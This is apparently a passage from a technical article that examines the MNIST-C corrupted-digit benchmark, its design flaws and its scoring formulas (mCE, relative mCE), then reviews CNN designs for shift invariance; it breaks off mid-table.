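The first two criteria conflict, because a harsher corruption causes more errors but also makes the digit harder to read. In *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026) applied 11 of the MNIST-C corruptions at mild, moderate and severe settings and the other four at a single setting, then had four networks label the results. They dropped seven of these 37 settings because the networks hardly ever disagreed or made mistakes. At harsher settings, some digits began to look like other digits.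 Impulse noise filled the gaps in a 5 until it resembled an 8, and shot noise closed the top of a 4 until it resembled a 9.

### The 15 corruptions

Mu and Gilmer adapted seven of the corruptions from Hendrycks and Dietterich's code. Six belong to the main ImageNet-C set. The seventh, spatter, is one of a few extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich provided for checking models during development.

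| Group | Corruption | Effect on the image | From ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Shot noise | Brightness becomes grainy, as in a photograph taken in poor light | Yes |
| Noise | Impulse noise | Scattered pixels turn black or white | Yes |
| Blur | Glass blur | Nearby pixels trade places, as if behind frosted glass | Yes |
| Blur | Motion blur | The digit smears along a random line | Yes |
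| Geometric change | Translate | The digit moves away from the centre | No |
| Geometric change | Rotate | The digit tilts | No |
| Geometric change | Scale | The digit changes size | No |
| Geometric change | Shear | The digit slants, like italic type | No |
| Lighting and weather | Brightness | The whole image becomes lighter | Yes |
| Lighting and weather | Fog | An uneven haze covers the image | Yes |
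| Lighting and weather | Spatter | Random blotches hide small areas | Yes (extra set) |
| Added or removed strokes | Stripe | Black and white trade places in a vertical band down the middle | No |
| Added or removed strokes | Dotted line | A dotted line crosses the image at a random angle | No |
| Added or removed strokes | Zigzag | A zigzag crosses the image at a random angle | No |
| Added or removed strokes | Canny edges | Thin outlines replace the solid strokes | No |

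Shot noise imitates random variation in the number of photons reaching a camera sensor. The variation is larger where there is more light, so it mostly affects the strokes and their grey edges. Impulse noise imitates faulty pixels and can put white specks anywhere on the black background.

The fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, a standard way to draw clouds. It starts with brightness values at the corners of a square and repeatedly fills in the points between them. Each new point gets the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, and the random amounts shrink as the grid becomes finer. This produces large soft patches with smaller irregularities inside them.

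Brightness affects digits differently from photographs because it mainly lightens the digits' black background. When Islam, Kristiadi and Milani brightened images, the networks still assigned the ten labels about equally often on CIFAR-10 photographs, but on MNIST their answers shifted heavily towards a few digits, especially 8. Results for a corruption in MNIST-C may therefore not carry over to the corruption of the same name in ImageNet-C.

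The Canny edge detector marks the places where brightness changes sharply and leaves everything else black. A thick stroke has such a change on each side, so it becomes two thin parallel lines with a black gap between them, which leaves the digit hollow but the same shape.

### The unstated size of the geometric changes

Mu and Gilmer apply translate, rotate, scale and shear as affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight and parallel lines parallel. The standard forms of these operations, with positions measured from the centre of the image, are:

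| Corruption | New position of the point (x, y) | What sets the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Translate | (x + a, y + b) | The distances a and b, in pixels |
| Rotate | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ) | The angle θ |
| Scale | (kx, ky) | The factor k |
| Shear | (x + my, y) | The slant m |

The paper does not state the size of any of these changes. This is a serious omission for translate, the corruption that harmed Conv1 most, because Conv1's low accuracy would indicate greater brittleness if the digits moved by two pixels than if they moved by eight. To compare it with Kauderer-Abrams's results for shifts of up to 10 pixels, readers have to look up the distance in the released code.

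The margins around an MNIST digit show roughly how far it can move before it loses part of a stroke. A digit that fills its 20×20 box has about four free pixels on each side within the 28×28 frame, and a narrow digit such as a 1 has more room to move sideways. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) notes that a shift is certain to preserve the label if it is no larger than the margin on that side, and for this reason limits its random shifts of training digits to two pixels.

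Another MNIST variant, affNIST, avoids both problems. The University of Toronto placed digits in 40×40-pixel frames, moved and distorted them, and published the exact transformation of every image. Researchers can therefore plot accuracy against the distance each digit was moved, which they cannot do from the paper's description of MNIST-C.

### Files, severities and the training split

MNIST-C is a fixed set of images that anyone can download. Many of the corruptions have random features, such as the direction of a blur or the position of a blotch. Every network is tested on the same corrupted images, so a difference between two networks' scores can't come from one being tested on easier corruptions. Mu and Gilmer contrast this with research on adversarial perturbations, where later attacks have repeatedly refuted published claims of robustness. They also released the source code but warn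 that it is too slow to corrupt images during training.

TensorFlow packages the same files as *mnist_corrupted*, with as many training and test images per corruption as MNIST itself. The 15 corruptions therefore make 150,000 corrupted test images, all drawn from the same 10,000 handwritten digits. TensorFlow also includes an unaltered version called "identity", which can be used to measure a network's accuracy on clean digits for comparison.

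The training images make it easy to misuse MNIST-C. For a network trained on foggy digits, fog is no longer out-of-distribution, so its score on fog doesn't measure how well it handles a change it has never encountered. Conv1 recovered nearly all its accuracy on any one corruption after further training on it. Mu and Gilmer therefore write that training on the benchmark's corruptions "defeats its purpose". Hendrycks and Dietterich gave the same warning about ImageNet-C and supplied the extra corruptions so that researchers could tune their models on corruptions outside the test set.

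Researchers can still use corrupted training digits if they keep the test corruptions separate. *OCSVM-Guided Representation Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) trained networks only on unaltered, motion-blurred and translated images of the digit 3. It then tested whether the networks could tell a 3 from an 8 in images with stripes, Canny edges or added brightness, none of which had appeared in training.

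A second download contains the 16 corruptions that Mu and Gilmer did not select. Eight of them come from the main ImageNet-C set: defocus blur, zoom blur, frost, snow, low contrast, JPEG compression, pixelation and elastic distortion. Others include a complete inversion of black and white, and "pessimal noise", whose pattern they had optimised to maximise Conv1's error. The appendix gives the total as 16 but describes only 15. The missing one is probably Gaussian noise, since it is the only main ImageNet-C corruption that appears in neither list.

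These 16 corruptions could serve for development, as the extra corruptions do for ImageNet-C, but some closely resemble the test corruptions. For example, speckle noise is similar to shot noise, and the superimposed line is similar to the dotted line and the zigzag. A network tuned on those would have an advantage on the test.

Some scores published under the name MNIST-C refer to a different data set. *RECAP* (2026) uses the name for its own set, which applies ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions to the MNIST test digits at five severities. That set has no translated digits, zigzags or Canny edges, so its scores are not comparable with those from Mu and Gilmer's set.

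### Weaknesses in the design

Mu and Gilmer tuned each corruption's severity "to a level that exposes blind spots of modern convolutional networks", so the test set is hard for CNNs by design. A candidate corruption that CNNs handled well at every legible severity had little chance of being selected. Conv1's average score shows that a CNN handles many legible changes badly, but it does not estimate how often CNNs fail on altered digits in general.

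The tuning could also distort comparisons with other kinds of network. A network whose weaknesses differ from those of CNNs might look more robust than it is, because nobody searched for the settings that harm it most. Even so, the two alternative architectures that Mu and Gilmer tested still scored lower than Conv1 on average. The tuning also did not make every corruption difficult. Shot noise lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points for each of their six models, so the case for calling it non-trivial is weak.

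The evidence that the corrupted digits are legible is weak. Mu and Gilmer checked the images by "thorough visual inspection", but they report no experiment with human readers and do not say how many images they examined. A notebook in the released code, *visualize corruptions*, displays the first 50 test digits under a chosen corruption, each with its correct label. This is a convenient way to find gross faults but a poor test of whether a digit is readable, because someone who has just seen the label "4" will probably see a 4 in the image.

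Mu and Gilmer compare networks with "human level performance" without having measured it. They show random samples of Conv1's errors and judge that most of these images are easy for a person. Some may not be, and without human error rates we don't know what a perfect score on MNIST-C would be.

Measuring human performance properly takes considerable effort. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) recruited 7,718 people online, who gave about 70,000 answers on corrupted ImageNet photographs and 50,000 on the originals. No participant saw the same photograph twice, even in a different version, so nobody could recognise a corrupted image from its clean original. Testing people on MNIST-C's ten digits would be much easier than testing them on ImageNet's many classes.

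Some of the corruptions are also hard to defend as realistic. Mu and Gilmer attribute each one to the camera, the environment or a physical modification of the digit. This is plausible for the geometric changes, since the digits on real cheques are rarely all centred and upright. Dotted lines and zigzags could be printed rules or crossings-out. But they count Canny edges as a physical modification, although an image-processing algorithm produces them and no ordinary accident turns solid handwriting into hollow outlines. They count the stripe as an environmental factor, but a shadow or a beam of light would darken or lighten a band of the image, not invert its black and white.

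The unrealistic corruptions strongly affect the result. Canny edges alone account for a quarter of the accuracy Conv1 loses across the 15 corruptions. This loss is still a weakness in the network, since people can read an outlined digit, but the operator of a cheque reader doesn't need to worry about it.

Because the set covers such different changes, an average over them can also hide what a method does well or badly. *Source-Free Adaptation to Measurement Shift via Bottom-Up Feature Restoration* (2021) reports average accuracy on MNIST-C both with and without the translate corruption, because translated digits violate an assumption behind some of its methods. Every method averaged at least 95% without translate, but none exceeded 79% on translate.

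Mu and Gilmer chose a single, moderate severity for each corruption. This keeps the set small and avoids many images in which the corruption would hide the digit, but a score at one level doesn't show whether a network gets gradually worse as severity increases or does well up to a point and then fails abruptly. *Fashion mnist corrupted*, a similar set with pictures of clothing, instead draws the severity at random for most corruptions, so it contains both subtle and very hard images. ImageNet-C's five levels show the whole decline, but the harshest can go too far. *SwordBench* (2026), a test of methods for steering image models, leaves out level 5 because the corruption often hides the object.

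## What MNIST-C found and how its scores are calculated

Mu and Gilmer tested six models on MNIST-C, none of which had trained on its corruptions. Conv1 is the plain CNN trained on clean digits. Conv2 and the two versions of Conv3 are CNNs with adversarial training. For Conv2 and one Conv3, projected gradient descent (PGD) produced the altered training images. This attack changes an image in many small steps, each of which increases the network's error. For the other Conv3, the altered images came from a second network that learned to generate harmful changes, a setup called a generative adversarial network (GAN).

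The other two models have different architectures. A capsule network arranges its neurons in small groups, each of which describes a part's presence, position and orientation. ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), Schott and colleagues' alternative to adversarial training, has a separate generative model for each of the ten digits and picks the digit whose model best reproduces the image.

### Accuracy on each corruption

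The table gives each model's accuracy in per cent. The last row gives the mean over the 15 corruptions, excluding the clean digits, and the columns run from the highest mean to the lowest.

| Test images | Conv1 | ABS | Conv3 (GAN) | Conv2 (PGD) | Conv3 (PGD) | Capsule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.22 | 98.99 | 98.93 | 98.40 | 98.45 | 99.39 |
| Shot noise | 98.26 | 97.34 | 98.38 | 98.05 | 98.16 | 98.27 |
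| Impulse noise | 95.20 | 97.10 | 50.26 | 57.47 | 55.72 | 85.45 |
| Glass blur | 94.01 | 90.63 | 94.74 | 93.93 | 94.19 | 93.54 |
| Motion blur | 93.67 | 82.45 | 92.95 | 93.53 | 92.42 | 90.58 |
| Shear | 97.68 | 97.50 | 97.39 | 97.02 | 97.36 | 98.37 |
| Scale | 96.01 | 86.19 | 92.30 | 85.93 | 91.91 | 96.26 |
| Rotate | 93.73 | 91.66 | 92.52 | 91.51 | 91.45 | 93.51 |
| Brightness | 97.32 | 98.08 | 31.03 | 44.64 | 10.36 | 19.67 |
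| Translate | 56.33 | 50.24 | 58.88 | 53.75 | 60.36 | 63.73 |
| Stripe | 91.47 | 24.39 | 76.31 | 62.54 | 80.20 | 30.30 |
| Fog | 91.68 | 52.14 | 62.31 | 65.21 | 50.08 | 16.31 |
| Spatter | 97.76 | 95.20 | 95.96 | 96.00 | 95.57 | 98.13 |
| Dotted line | 98.09 | 98.46 | 91.55 | 93.15 | 88.92 | 95.74 |
| Zigzag | 91.79 | 96.19 | 82.07 | 70.09 | 76.00 | 83.83 |
| Canny edges | 67.17 | 62.81 | 82.62 | 79.76 | 80.54 | 78.47 |
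| Mean of 15 | 90.68 | 81.36 | 79.95 | 78.84 | 77.55 | 76.14 |

Conv1 mislabelled 13,983 of the 150,000 corrupted images. Translate accounts for 4,367 of these errors and Canny edges for 3,283, together 55% of the total. Conv1 averaged 95.1% accuracy on the other 13 corruptions, so its overall mean understates its accuracy on each of those 13 and greatly overstates it on translate and Canny edges.

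Every model did badly on translate, the corruption that displaces the digits. Accuracies ranged from 50% to 64%, and the capsule network did best.

All five alternatives have a lower mean accuracy than Conv1, but Conv2 beats it on one corruption, Conv3 (PGD) on three, Conv3 (GAN) and ABS on four each, and the capsule network on six. Some of these leads are negligible, such as the capsule network's 0.01 percentage points on shot noise, which is one image in 10,000. Others are substantial. ABS is 4.4 points better on zigzags, and the three adversarially trained networks are 13 to 15 points better on Canny edges.

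The same three networks lose most of their accuracy on corruptions that light up parts of the black background: brightness, fog, impulse noise, stripes and zigzags. Conv3 (PGD) classifies about 10% of brightened digits correctly, about the same as random guessing. On shot noise, both kinds of blur, shear, rotation and spatter, the three networks' accuracy stays within 2.3 percentage points of Conv1's. This pattern is consistent with the pixel thresholds that Madry and colleagues found in such networks.

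Mu and Gilmer conclude that adversarial training lowers robustness to corruptions on MNIST. Their comparison can't fully establish this, because Conv1, Conv2 and Conv3 have different architectures and the table has no normally trained version of Conv2 or Conv3. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) support the conclusion in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. They used Madry and colleagues' architecture for their MNIST experiments and also found adversarially trained models less accurate on MNIST-C.

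### The clean digits in the published mean

Mu and Gilmer give Conv1's average accuracy on the benchmark as 91.21%. This is the mean of 16 accuracies, one for each of the 15 corruptions and one for the clean digits. Without the clean digits, the mean is 90.68%. The other five published means also include the clean digits. Including them raises a model's mean by one sixteenth of the gap between its clean accuracy and its average accuracy on corrupted images, so the weakest models gain most. Conv1 gains 0.5 points, while the capsule network gains 1.5, from 76.14% to 77.60%. The ranking of the six models is the same either way.

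Rusak and colleagues reported a record accuracy of 92.4% on MNIST-C in 2020. That is 1.2 points above Conv1's published mean and 1.7 points above its mean over the corruptions alone. This half-point difference between the two means matters when researchers compare a new method with the published figure.

Software can add the clean digits to the test without the user noticing. PyTorch-OOD's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.img.mnistc* treats them as a sixteenth subset, "identity", and includes it when a user requests "all". Conv1 would score 91.21% on that selection. In TensorFlow's catalogue, "identity" is the default setting, so a user who forgets to name a corruption will test the network on clean digits and may get a higher score than expected.

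Conv1 misclassifies 0.78% of clean digits and 9.32% of corrupted ones, about 12 times the error rate. Mu and Gilmer describe the increase as a factor of 10 in one place, up to 1000% in another, and 1100% in a third.

### Mean corruption error and its relative version

In a plain mean, a few difficult corruptions can outweigh all the others, as translate and Canny edges do for Conv1. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, wanted to adjust for such differences on ImageNet-C, where fog, for example, tends to hide an object more than added brightness does. They therefore divided each model's errors by those of a baseline model. Let E_f(c) be the error rate of model f on corruption c, and E_b(c) that of the baseline. The corruption error is

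CE(c) = E_f(c) / E_b(c)

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over all corruptions, usually multiplied by 100. The baseline scores 100, and lower scores are better. ImageNet-C has five severity levels for each corruption, and Hendrycks and Dietterich add up the errors across them before dividing. MNIST-C has only one level, so it doesn't need this step.

A model can have a low mCE simply because it makes few errors on any images, clean or corrupted. To measure how much a model deteriorates, Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtract the clean error:

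relative CE(c) = (E_f(c) − E_f(clean)) / (E_b(c) − E_b(clean))

The average over all corruptions is the relative mCE.

These two scores can rank the same networks in opposite orders. On ImageNet-C the baseline is AlexNet, which makes errors on 43.5% of clean photographs. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) lists its errors on each corruption, including 88.6% on Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 makes errors on 23.9% of clean photographs and has a CE of 80 on Gaussian noise, so it makes errors on about 71% of the noisy ones, fewer than AlexNet. But its error rate rises by 47 points from clean to noisy photographs, compared with 45 for AlexNet, which gives ResNet-50 a relative CE of about 104. Over all 15 corruptions, Hendrycks and Dietterich found that mCE improved from AlexNet to ResNet-50 while relative mCE suggested a decline.

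### The calculation for Conv2

Mu and Gilmer define both scores, with Conv1 as the baseline, but publish only the relative mCE. Conv2's is 449.09. Since a rise in error equals a fall in accuracy, the accuracies in the table are enough to reproduce it. On brightness, Conv2 falls from 98.40% to 44.64% and Conv1 from 99.22% to 97.32%:

(98.40 − 44.64) / (99.22 − 97.32) = 53.76 / 1.90 ≈ 28.3

The same calculation for the other corruptions gives 15 ratios that add up to 67.4. Dividing by 15 and multiplying by 100 yields the published 449. The clean digits play no part in this average, because their ratio would be 0/0. The published mean accuracy and the published relative mCE thus cover different sets of images. Seven of the 15 ratios are:

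| Corruption | Points lost by Conv2 | Points lost by Conv1 | Ratio | Share of Conv2's relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 53.76 | 1.90 | 28.3 | 42% |
| Impulse noise | 40.93 | 4.02 | 10.2 | 15% |
| Dotted line | 5.25 | 1.13 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Stripe | 35.86 | 7.75 | 4.6 | 7% |
| Fog | 33.19 | 7.54 | 4.4 | 7% |
| Translate | 44.65 | 42.89 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Canny edges | 18.64 | 32.05 | 0.6 | 1% |

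Brightness accounts for 42% of the score because Conv1 loses hardly any accuracy on it. Conv2 loses almost nine times as many points on translate as on dotted line, but dotted line counts more than four times as much towards the score.

Conv2 makes 2.3 times as many errors as Conv1 on average (21.2% against 9.3%), and the ratio of their average losses is also 2.3 after subtracting the clean errors. Conv2's score of 449 is higher than these ratios suggest because the calculation divides Conv2's loss by Conv1's for each corruption and then averages the results.

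The next table shows the result of each formula for all six models. The second column compares each model's mean error with Conv1's. Conv1 is set to 100 on all three scores.

| Model | Mean error, 15 corruptions | Ratio of mean errors × 100 | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv1 | 9.3% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| ABS | 18.6% | 200 | 222 | 234 |
| Conv3 (GAN) | 20.0% | 215 | 403 | 497 |
| Conv2 (PGD) | 21.2% | 227 | 387 | 449 |
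| Conv3 (PGD) | 22.5% | 241 | 473 | 579 |
| Capsule | 23.9% | 256 | 427 | 531 |

Conv1 ranks first and ABS second under every formula, but the other four models change order. The capsule network makes the most errors, while Conv3 (PGD) has the worst mCE and relative mCE. Conv3 (GAN) makes fewer errors than Conv2 but has a worse mCE and relative mCE.

The gap between ABS and the other models changes even more. ABS and Conv3 (GAN) differ by 1.4 points in mean error, but the relative mCE of Conv3 (GAN) is more than twice as high. Nearly all of that difference comes from brightness, one of the 15 corruptions, where ABS does slightly better than Conv1. Without brightness, the relative mCE of the five alternatives would range from 247 to 289 instead of 234 to 579.

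### How the baseline weights the corruptions

Dividing by the baseline's error weights each corruption, so a model's errors count more on corruptions where the baseline makes fewer. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich, AlexNet is only a convenient choice and "any baseline will do". This is reasonable for ImageNet-C, where AlexNet does badly on every corruption. Its error rates range from 56% on brightness to 92% on impulse noise, so the largest weight in the mCE is only 1.6 times the smallest. In the relative mCE, the ratio is about 3.8.

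On MNIST-C, Conv1's error rates range from 1.74% on shot noise to 43.67% on translate. One extra percentage point of error on shot noise raises a model's mCE by the same amount as 25 extra points on translate, and its relative mCE by the same amount as 45. A method that fixed the errors on displaced digits would barely improve its score, although Conv1 makes the most errors on them.

Small divisors also make the score unstable. Suppose Conv1 had classified 97.82% of the brightened digits correctly instead of 97.32%, or 50 more images. Conv2's ratio on brightness would rise from 28.3 to 38.4 and its relative mCE from 449 to 516, even though Conv2 had not changed. Retraining the same network from different random weights could easily produce a difference of that size. Mu and Gilmer report one figure per model and corruption, with no range from repeated training runs.

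The division still has some merit. If an ordinary CNN handles brightness almost perfectly and a supposedly more robust network fails on more than half of the images, that is a serious defect, and the division makes it show up as a high score. An unweighted mean is also biased, because more than half of Conv1's result depends on the severities that Mu and Gilmer chose for translate and Canny edges.

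In principle, each corruption's weight should reflect how often it occurs in the application. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as a classifier's expected accuracy when corruptions occur at their real-world frequencies. Those frequencies would differ between, say, a cheque reader and a phone camera, and nobody has supplied them for MNIST-C. Equal weights and weights based on Conv1's errors are both substitutes for them.

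Newer benchmarks handle the baseline in different ways. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a test of vision-language models, uses the least accurate model on each question set, which is Gemma-3-12B on one set and Molmo2-8B on another. The lowest mCE was 62.9 on the first set and 85.0 on the second, but these scores can't be compared directly because the baselines differ. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) argues that a score for comparing architectures should depend only on the model being tested. It still reports mCE and relative mCE, but only as comparisons with a stated reference.

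### Different quantities under the name mCE

Some papers use the name mCE for a plain average of error rates. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework for Deep Model Robustness* (2021) drops the baseline from the formulas for mCE and relative mCE, so its relative mCE is the error on corrupted images minus the clean error. *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random Lp-norm Corruptions* (2023) sets the baseline's error to 100% for every corruption, which also gives a plain average. Hendrycks and Dietterich explicitly allow this. The paper averages over 19 corruptions instead of 15. *MoireDB* (2025) describes mCE as an average over the 15 corruption categories and does not mention a baseline.

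An mCE score can look like a plausible average error, and vice versa. On ImageNet-C, ResNet-50 has an average error of 60.8% and an mCE of 76.7 with AlexNet as the baseline, so a reader who confused the two would think the network had become much better or worse. The confusion would be easier to spot on MNIST-C, because Conv2's mean error is 21.2% and its mCE is 387.

The name MNIST-C causes similar problems. *Domain Adaptation via Feature Refinement* (2025) lists MNIST-C among its test sets and describes them all as having five severity levels, but Mu and Gilmer's set has only one. Results on images at several severities, such as the images Islam, Kristiadi and Milani generated, are not comparable with those in the six-model table.

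### A low relative mCE with a high clean error

*RECAP*, which Heng Zhang revised in November 2026, shows how much the choice of data and formula can affect a result. Its method passes each image through a network of randomly connected units with fixed weights, then compares the pattern of active units with a stored prototype for each digit. Zhang trained this model and four others only on clean MNIST digits.

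The paper's own version of MNIST-C, described earlier, has no translated digits and shares only six corruptions with Mu and Gilmer's set. The paper also uses a different baseline, an AlexNet whose convolutional layers were pretrained on ImageNet photographs and kept frozen while the rest of the network was trained on digits. The method's relative mCE of 34.1 therefore can't be compared with the 234 that ABS scored against Conv1.

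These are some of the results. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, here a small network without convolutions, and ESN-Ridge combines the same kind of random network with a conventional linear classifier. The last four columns show the relative CE on single corruptions.

| Model | Clean error | Relative mCE | Shot noise | Motion blur | Zoom blur | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2.1% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
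| ResNet-18 | 0.9% | 99.9 | 77 | 123 | 132 | 108 |
| ESN-Ridge | 6.3% | 55.0 | 14 | 81 | 41 | 93 |
| MLP | 1.9% | 52.1 | 10 | 72 | 20 | 98 |
| RECAP | 11.7% | 34.1 | 5 | 72 | 27 | 70 |

RECAP has the best relative mCE by a wide margin, but it also misclassifies 11.7% of clean digits, 13 times as many as ResNet-18. Relative mCE does not penalize these errors because the formula subtracts them before comparing the models. In the extreme case, a classifier that labeled every image "3" would be wrong on about 90% of the digits with or without corruption, so its relative mCE would be 0, far better than RECAP's.

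Zhang's appendix lists error rates at each severity, but part of the comparison can be worked out from the main results. A model's error on a corruption equals its clean error plus its relative CE times the accuracy AlexNet lost on that corruption. RECAP and the MLP both have a relative CE of 72 on motion blur, so their error rates rise by the same amount. RECAP's clean error is 9.8 points higher than the MLP's, so its motion-blur error is also about 9.8 points higher.

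On shot noise, RECAP's relative CE is 5 and the MLP's is 10. AlexNet's error rate was 2.1% on clean images, so corruption can have raised it by at most 97.9 points. RECAP's error rate therefore rose by at most about 5 points less than the MLP's, which is half of what it needed to make up for its higher error rate on clean images. The same argument applies to defocus blur, glass blur, zoom blur, elastic distortion and pixelation. In total, the plain MLP made fewer errors than RECAP, the method with the best robustness score, on at least 7 of the 15 corruptions.

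On corruptions where AlexNet lost a lot of accuracy, RECAP may have the lower error rate. On fog, for example, RECAP makes fewer errors than the MLP if AlexNet lost more than 35 points, and fewer than ResNet-18 if AlexNet lost more than about 28. RECAP could therefore be useful for badly degraded images, but ResNet-18 would be the better choice for clean ones. Zhang does not recommend RECAP as a replacement for conventional classifiers on clean data.

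RECAP's relative CE on JPEG compression is −15, meaning it made fewer errors on compressed digits than on clean ones. Zhang suggests that compression may remove some distracting detail. Only a model that makes many errors on clean digits can have a ratio this far below zero, since a network that misreads 0.9% of them can lower its error rate by at most 0.9 percentage points.

The clean accuracies in Mu and Gilmer's table are all within one percentage point of each other, so subtracting the clean error has little effect, and the small divisors cause the distortion. With RECAP, the subtraction itself is the main problem. Publishing the underlying error rates lets readers see both problems.

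### How to report a result

*uTHCD-C* (2026), a benchmark of corrupted handwritten Tamil characters, gives the accuracy for each corruption alongside the mCE. Users need these separate accuracies to choose between networks, because a single average hides how well a network handles each corruption. One version of VGG16 scored 95.8% on characters with thinned strokes but 11.1% under impulse noise. It did better than EfficientNet, another CNN, under Gaussian noise (86.1% against 71.5%) but much worse under altered contrast (77.2% against 96.8%).

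For a result on MNIST-C, the following steps prevent most of the misunderstandings described above:

1. Name the source of the images. If they are Mu and Gilmer's released files, say so and give the version. If they are newly generated, publish the code and the severities. Even the file format can matter: Rusak and colleagues note that earlier researchers measured lower accuracy on ImageNet-C's compressed JPEG files than on the same corruptions applied directly in memory.
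2. Give the clean error and the absolute error on each of the 15 corruptions. Leave the clean digits out of the average and state how many corruptions it covers.
3. State whether the training images included any of the test corruptions or close relatives of them. In their ImageNet-C results, Rusak and colleagues put such scores in brackets.
4. Report mCE or relative mCE only as an addition. Print the formula, name the baseline and list its errors on clean images and on every corruption, so that readers can recalculate the score.
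5. Train the model several times from different random weights and give the range of results, particularly if the claimed improvement is only a point or two.

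## Trials of architectures designed to resist shifts

Researchers have tried to build shift invariance into networks by changing the steps that break it, mainly strides and flattening. Several of these designs are proven to give the same output after any circular shift, but the proofs do not cover realistic shifts, which bring new content into the frame.

### Removing the strides

The simplest remedy is to use a stride of 1 in every layer. Azulay and Weiss trained two small CNNs similar to AlexNet on CIFAR-10, one with subsampling and one without, and both were about 80% accurate. They then shrank the test photographs, placed them in a black frame and moved them by one pixel. The predictions of the network without subsampling never changed, although it had not trained on photographs of that size. Its stability therefore did not depend on the test images resembling the training images, unlike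 the stability that networks learn from augmentation.

The drawback of removing strides is the extra computation. A network with a total stride of 32 reduces a 224×224 image to final feature maps of 7×7, or 49 positions. Without strides, the same maps would have 50,176 positions, 1,024 times as many. Later filters would also cover a smaller part of the scene, so the network would need more layers or wider filters to relate distant parts of an object. Azulay and Weiss do not consider the approach feasible for large images. They also warn that guaranteed invariance could lower accuracy on data sets with a strong photographer's bias, though it did not on CIFAR-10.

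### Averaging instead of flattening

Alabau-Bosque and colleagues took a VGG16 with trained convolutional layers and compared four ways of passing its features to the final layer. "Base" flattens the last feature maps. "Final" takes the global average of each map. "Multi" uses averages from five depths of the network, and "Flat" combines those averages with the flattened maps. They used 160 ImageNet classes, with 60,000 photographs for training and 10,000 for testing.

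Base has exactly as many trainable weights as one flattening layer needs to connect 512 maps of 8×8 positions to 160 classes. Base and Final therefore seem to differ only in how they summarise the last maps, so comparing them is a good test of flattening.

The researchers shifted the photographs by up to 50 pixels in each direction and filled the gaps by surrounding each photograph with copies of itself. If the copies were not mirrored, this amounts to a circular shift.

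| Version | Trainable weights | Mean accuracy over all shifts | Mean loss compared with no shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5,243,040 | 64% | 9 points |
| Final | 82,080 | 66.4% | 6 points |
| Multi | 235,680 | 63.6% | 5 points |
| Flat | 5,478,560 | 67% | 9 points |

The paper's abstract combines the best results of two versions, taking the 82,000 weights and 66.4% accuracy from Final and the 5-point loss from Multi. Adding the loss to the mean accuracy gives the accuracy on unshifted photographs, which is about 73% for Base, 72% for Final and 69% for Multi. Multi's smaller loss is therefore partly due to its lower accuracy on unshifted photographs. Final is more convincing because it is only about one point less accurate than Base on unshifted photographs and loses a third less under shifts. The averages did not make Flat more stable, presumably because it also kept the position-specific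 weights.

Averaging helped much less here than on displaced MNIST digits, where the flattening network lost nearly all its accuracy at the worst positions. The Final version still lost 6 points, and it keeps the pooling steps that cause aliasing. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated or rescaled the photographs instead of shifting them, the versions that relied only on averages did no better than the Base version.

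### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's 2019 method keeps the strides but blurs each feature map before subsampling it. In max pooling, the network takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then keeps every second value. In a strided convolution, the network applies the filter at every position, applies the ReLU, and then blurs and subsamples the result.

In Zhang's example row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1, a circular shift of one pixel doubled the average output of ordinary max pooling from 1/2 to 1. The table uses a blur with the weights ¼, ½ and ¼.

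| Step | Original | Shifted one pixel to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Row | 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 | 1 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 |
| Maximum of each pixel and its right neighbour | 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 |
| After the blur | ½ ¾ 1 ¾ ½ ¾ 1 ¾ | ¾ ½ ¾ 1 ¾ ½ ¾ 1 |
| Places 1, 3, 5 and 7 | ½ 1 ½ 1 | ¾ ¾ ¾ ¾ |
| Global average | ¾ | ¾ |

The averages now agree, but the individual values do not, so a later ReLU can make the averages differ again.

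Blurring works fairly well on small images. In *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026) trained four sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without blurring. Blurring raised consistency from 89–92% to 96.5–98.1% and also raised accuracy.

The benefit on ImageNet was smaller. Azulay and Weiss tested blurred versions of three ImageNet classifiers on photographs shrunk and placed in a frame. A one-pixel shift changed the answer for about 15% of the photographs, compared with 18% to 20% for the ordinary PyTorch networks in their main experiment. With normally sized crops, the blurred networks were stable on typical photographs, but the rate of changed answers rose to 20% on the least typical ones, so blurring did not remove the dependence on familiar images.

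Too much blurring can lower accuracy because it removes detail that the network needs. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that adding low-pass filters to every convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 could reduce its accuracy on unshifted ImageNet photographs from 76.5% to about 61%. Adding filters only to the strided skip connections, which cannot learn to blur, instead raised accuracy to 77.2%. Also adding them to the max pooling and the strided blocks raised it to 77.5%. The researchers did not add one to the first layer because its 7×7 filters are large enough to learn a blur.

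### Choosing the sampling grid from the content

An ordinary stride of 2 always keeps the same positions in a row, either the odd or the even ones. In 2021, Chaman and Dokmanić proposed adaptive polyphase sampling, which chooses which positions to keep based on the content. The network keeps the candidate grid with the largest sum of squared values. In two dimensions there are four candidates, one for each combination of odd or even rows and columns.

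| | Original | Shifted one pixel to the right |
|---|---|---|
| Feature map | 1 4 0 2 0 1 0 0 | 0 1 4 0 2 0 1 0 |
| Odd places | 1 0 0 0 (energy 1) | 0 4 2 1 (energy 21) |
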